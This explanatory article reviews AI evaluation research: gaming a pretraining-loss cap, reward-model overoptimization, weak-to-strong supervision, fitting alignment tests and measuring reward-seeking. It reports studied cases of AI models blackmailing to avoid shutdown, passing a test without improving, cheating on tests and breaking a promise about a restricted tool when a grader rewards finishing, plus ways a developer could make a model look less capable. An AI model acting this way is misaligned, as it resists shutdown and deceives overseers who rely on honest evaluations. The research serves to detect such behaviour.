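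Ivanov infers that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress if the result carries over to the leading closed models. He considers that far from certain. A developer that could no longer improve its pretraining would presumably put more effort into everything else, so the past rate may understate the speed of progress under a cap. Newer models also tend to have better bases, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the date from that of the base with only 19 models.

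The relationship between loss and ability may also be changing. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's curve. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. METR found no comparable acceleration in the capability index, according to 机器之心. The index may lag behind the loss, or the same drop in loss may now bring a smaller gain in ability. In either case, a developer can't infer one from the other.

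### When developers want a worse score

Developers usually have a motive to make benchmark scores look better than they should. A limit on loss would reverse this, because a company near the limit would want its model to look worse at prediction. Kaplan's second drawback is that the company could raise its loss with almost no sacrifice. As 机器之心 recounts the argument, a developer could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or leave the test text in a format the model doesn't expect. The loss would rise, but after reinforcement learning the model could be as good as ever. Customers pay for a model's abilities rather than its pretraining loss, so a developer that wanted a lower capability score would have to damage its product or lie.

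Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, yet could be extremely capable. A milder version of this problem is harder to spot. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the model gives these tokens such low probability that each adds an extra 100 nats of loss. The average loss would rise by 0.1 nats per token, enough to hide about two thirds of the fall in loss from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

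Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data, and by briefly retraining a model to bring out abilities it appears to lack. Legitimate changes are harder to judge. For example, a developer might start training its models to predict several tokens at once because that works better, and it isn't obvious whether the higher next-token loss would count as cheating. They still favor a cap as one part of a larger agreement. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most alternatives, short of deliberate sabotage.

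The third drawback is that a cap on pretraining would probably push developers to apply much heavier reinforcement learning to smaller base models, which Kaplan considers riskier. His evidence is automated audits of four Claude models that went through the same later training. The score for misaligned behavior, where lower is better, fell as the base model got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of recognizing that it was being tested, which could account for part of its good score.

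Pachocki has the opposite worry. As loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so monitors have less reasoning to read. Kaplan accepts the finding but expects the monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch. Neither has an experiment that settles which risk is larger, and audits of four models from one company can't settle it.

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add three measurements taken after training: a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also have independent evaluators work inside the companies. The index reflects gains from reinforcement learning, but it is built from benchmarks, which saturate and which developers can train their models for. Anthropic's version also tested Claude in its best internal configuration but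 OpenAI's models in their public one.

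## Overfitting to a reward model or a weaker supervisor

Pretraining loss barely reflects the effects of reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning on human preferences introduces a kind of overfitting that a held-out test can miss completely. Alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves, often starts with people comparing pairs of answers. Developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will choose, as a proxy for what people want, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

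Suppose raters tend to pick the longer of two answers, and the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. A language model trained with this reward model will then write long answers to every new prompt, and its reward scores will be as high on new prompts as on training prompts. The generalization gap measured with the reward model is zero, but people may like the answers less than before.

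*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats ordinary overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In ordinary overfitting, the flawed measure is the score on a finite sample, so more data helps. But if a reward model misjudges how the length of a response affects its quality, training on more prompts doesn't correct the error.

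### Gold and proxy rewards

Collecting enough human ratings to detect this kind of overfitting would be too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. Then they optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's answers.

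They optimized in two ways. Best-of-*n* samples *n* answers from the unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. The table shows best-of-*n* on one question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| *n* | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
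| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, so it is imperfect too. Scores on single questions are noisy, but averaged over many questions, the gold score rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the KL divergence, which here measures how far the optimized model's answers have moved from the starting model's. For best-of-*n* it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives 1.4 nats for the best of 10 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, two curves fitted the gold scores:

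$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficients α and β differ for each method and reward model. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how soon it starts to fall. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and the reinforcement learning curve at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it up to *n* = 60,000, where it still predicted well. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, so it probably fails for very small values of *d*.

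Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the gold score began to fall only after more optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Making four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, but training on four times as many comparisons did. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same held-out loss withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data.

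Random noise in the proxy score cannot explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, and both are normally distributed, an answer with a proxy score 2 above average has an expected gold score 1 above average. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but the expected gold score still rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better across the lengths in that data but not at ten times those lengths.

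They also point out that human labels can differ from what people really want, as when raters rewarded a robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. Their setup cannot detect this second error because it treats the gold model as the truth.

### Equal KL, unequal optimization

Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-*n*, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. Within one method, KL gave clean trends. It also depends only on a model's outputs, so changing the weights without changing the outputs does not affect it. The table illustrates the difference between methods with invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-*n* and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

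| KL divergence | Gold score, best-of-*n* | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 55 | −3.5 | 1.48 (peak) |

At a KL of 6.25, further optimization is about to become harmful with best-of-*n*, while reinforcement learning still has room to improve. Best-of-*n* would also need about 200 billion candidates per prompt to reach a KL of 25. Reinforcement learning can reach it by running longer, since its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

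The two methods differ because KL counts every change in the answers, whether or not it affects their quality. Suppose the starting model opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and training makes it always say "Sure". This adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, without making the answers better. Ten independent changes of this kind add 6.9 nats, more than choosing the best of 1,000 answers does. But a model whose rate of dangerous advice rises from 1% to 10% of its answers may have moved by only 0.14 nats.

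Plotting the gold score against the proxy score made the two methods look more alike, although reinforcement learning still peaked at a higher gold score. The proxy score can serve as a common scale only for methods that use the same reward model.

### Training directly on preferences

Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods raise the probability of the answers people preferred relative to the ones they rejected, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used three such methods and seven penalty strengths to train models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries were better than those in the data set.

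The win rate rose and then fell as KL grew for all three methods. Many models performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse. They had not yet seen any example twice, so repeated examples could not have caused the decline. The smallest models declined soonest.

Rafailov and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well. A quadratic in *d*, essentially the best-of-*n* curve, fitted about equally well, so the data confirm that win rates rise and then fall but don't show which formula is right. For DPO, neither the training loss nor the accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones was closely related to summary quality. Using GPT-4 as a stand-in for human readers adds another source of error.

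How far a developer can safely optimize should depend on how much preference data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified setting in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*, the average gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

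Here *p* is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a new prompt. If *p* is 0.001 and *M* is 300,000, the logarithm is 6.4, so increasing the KL beyond 6.4 nats does not raise the limit above 3.6σ. With ten times as many comparisons, the largest useful KL rises to 8.7 nats and the limit to 4.2σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the best gold score followed the square root of ln *M* with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for the square root of *M* and 0.571 for *M* itself. Plain ln *M* reached 0.990, so the two logarithmic forms are practically indistinguishable for that proxy. The result held for best-of-*n* and a method that reweights sampled answers by their proxy score, but they have not yet tested it with human preferences or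 reinforcement learning.

In the theory, the proxy is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, so further optimization eventually stops helping but does no harm on average. The decline that Gao and colleagues saw must come from proxies that are worse estimates than this.

### Performance gap recovered

People may eventually have to supervise models whose work they cannot fully judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a small-scale version at OpenAI in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. They trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a large model, the student, on those labels, errors included. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels as a ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

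$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 50%. If the ceiling is 72% instead, the PGR rises to 10/12, or 83%, even though the student's answers are the same.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student | What raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
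| 22 language classification tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 40% when the models were close in size | Falls | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | No improvement | First training the student on the text of the answers, without the preferences |

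For the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, rewarding confidence raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. PGR was lowest for preference prediction, the task closest to real alignment training. None of the methods worked in every setting.

Students also overfitted to their supervisors. When the two models were far apart in ability, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of the first pass over the data. Stopping training at peak accuracy, which requires the correct labels to identify, would have raised the PGR by about 5 points on preference prediction and 15 on the language tasks. Even with unlimited data from the supervisor, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would copy all its errors and have a PGR of zero. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this with error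 bounds and advises against training too long on weak labels.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues caution that this may not hold for future models, because models trained on human text may become very good at predicting human mistakes. The students in their experiments may also have seen similar questions answered correctly in pretraining, which would make it easier to do better than the supervisor.

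### Problems with the ratio

PGR was meant to put different tasks on one scale, but it becomes unstable when the ceiling is close to the supervisor's accuracy. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models with several weak-to-strong methods. One student was 15.67 points less accurate than its supervisor, and the ceiling was about 5.3 points above the supervisor, which gave a PGR of −295%. Another student was only 3.42 points less accurate than its supervisor, but its PGR was −1,315% because the ceiling was only about 0.26 points above the supervisor.

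Studies also define the ceiling differently. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) uses the score of the student model trained with reinforcement learning. If that raised the ceiling in the example from 80% to 90%, the PGR would fall from 50% to 33%. The source of the supervisor's score can also differ. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) takes it from small ready-made chat models.

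Le and colleagues instead report the student's gain in accuracy over its supervisor, both on data from the training source and on different preference data. A net score is the second gain minus any loss on the training source. These differences don't become arbitrarily large, but they are harder to compare across tasks, because a gain of 3 points means more when the ceiling is 4 points away than when it is 30.

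The separate gains do contain information that PGR leaves out. One student had a PGR of 1,537.5% on its own data set but was 0.39 points less accurate than its supervisor on another data set about harmlessness. A Llama student trained on weak labels, by contrast, gained 1.74 points on its own data and 0.60 on a second data set, but 5.79 on a third. The gain on familiar data is therefore a poor predictor of the gain after distribution shift, and can be either too high or too low.

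*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a ratio for deciding whether to use weak labels at all. It divides the avoidable error of a strong model trained on a few correct labels by that of a strong model trained on weak ones, so a value above 1 favors the weak labels. For example, avoidable errors of 12% and 10% give 1.2. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a measure that needs no correct labels. It compares the internal representations of the supervisor and the student, and it correlated strongly with student performance across different supervisors of the same student.

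### Fitting the alignment test

In 2025, Anthropic tested AI models in fictional dilemmas, including one where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and some models did. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train such behavior out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, which took the unethical option in 22% of test cases.

Training on about 10,000 examples that resembled the test, in which the assistant behaved well, reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%. But this training did not improve the model's results on separate automated audits, which look for many other kinds of misbehavior, so the low rate mostly meant that the model had learned to handle the test.

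In a very different data set, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. With 3 million tokens, a twenty-eighth as much text, it matched the improvement on the test and did best on the audits. Two models with nearly the same test score thus differed on behavior the test did not cover. The quality of the explanations mattered most. When Claude did not rewrite the answers to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate on the test was 19%.

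In another experiment, documents about those values, mixed with stories of AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and that audits cover a finite set of failures. The audits were also an older version of Anthropic's own, so an outside audit would be a stronger check.

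### Siding with the grader

Even a broad audit has trouble detecting a model that behaves well because it expects to be graded. Whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior, such a model gives the same answers as one that does what its developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what a model had learned about its grader.

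One experiment trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. For the other, the preferences were reversed. If the first copy uses the grader's style in 90% of its programs and the second uses that style in 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favor. Documents about the grader alone wouldn't have been enough, because a model might conclude that users want the same thing. Stating the preferences in the prompt wouldn't work either, since models sometimes recognize this as a test.

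The method passed two checks. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified which party each of three models had been trained to please. It also measured a gap of 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 in the original. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, reports a much smaller change for a second model, Kimi K2.5, whose training had instilled cheating less strongly.

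Højmark and colleagues then tested versions saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader, while the gaps between other parties changed little. In another evaluation, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

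| Version | Documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents described a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. The late version looked honest, keeping its promises 91% of the time, but only after training on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. After training on documents that said the opposite, it broke its promises about as often as it had before training on either set.

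The evidence comes from one training run, and the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. The invented documents may also have favored one party despite the balancing. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested, because a model might pay close attention to its grader when it writes code and much less in ordinary conversation.
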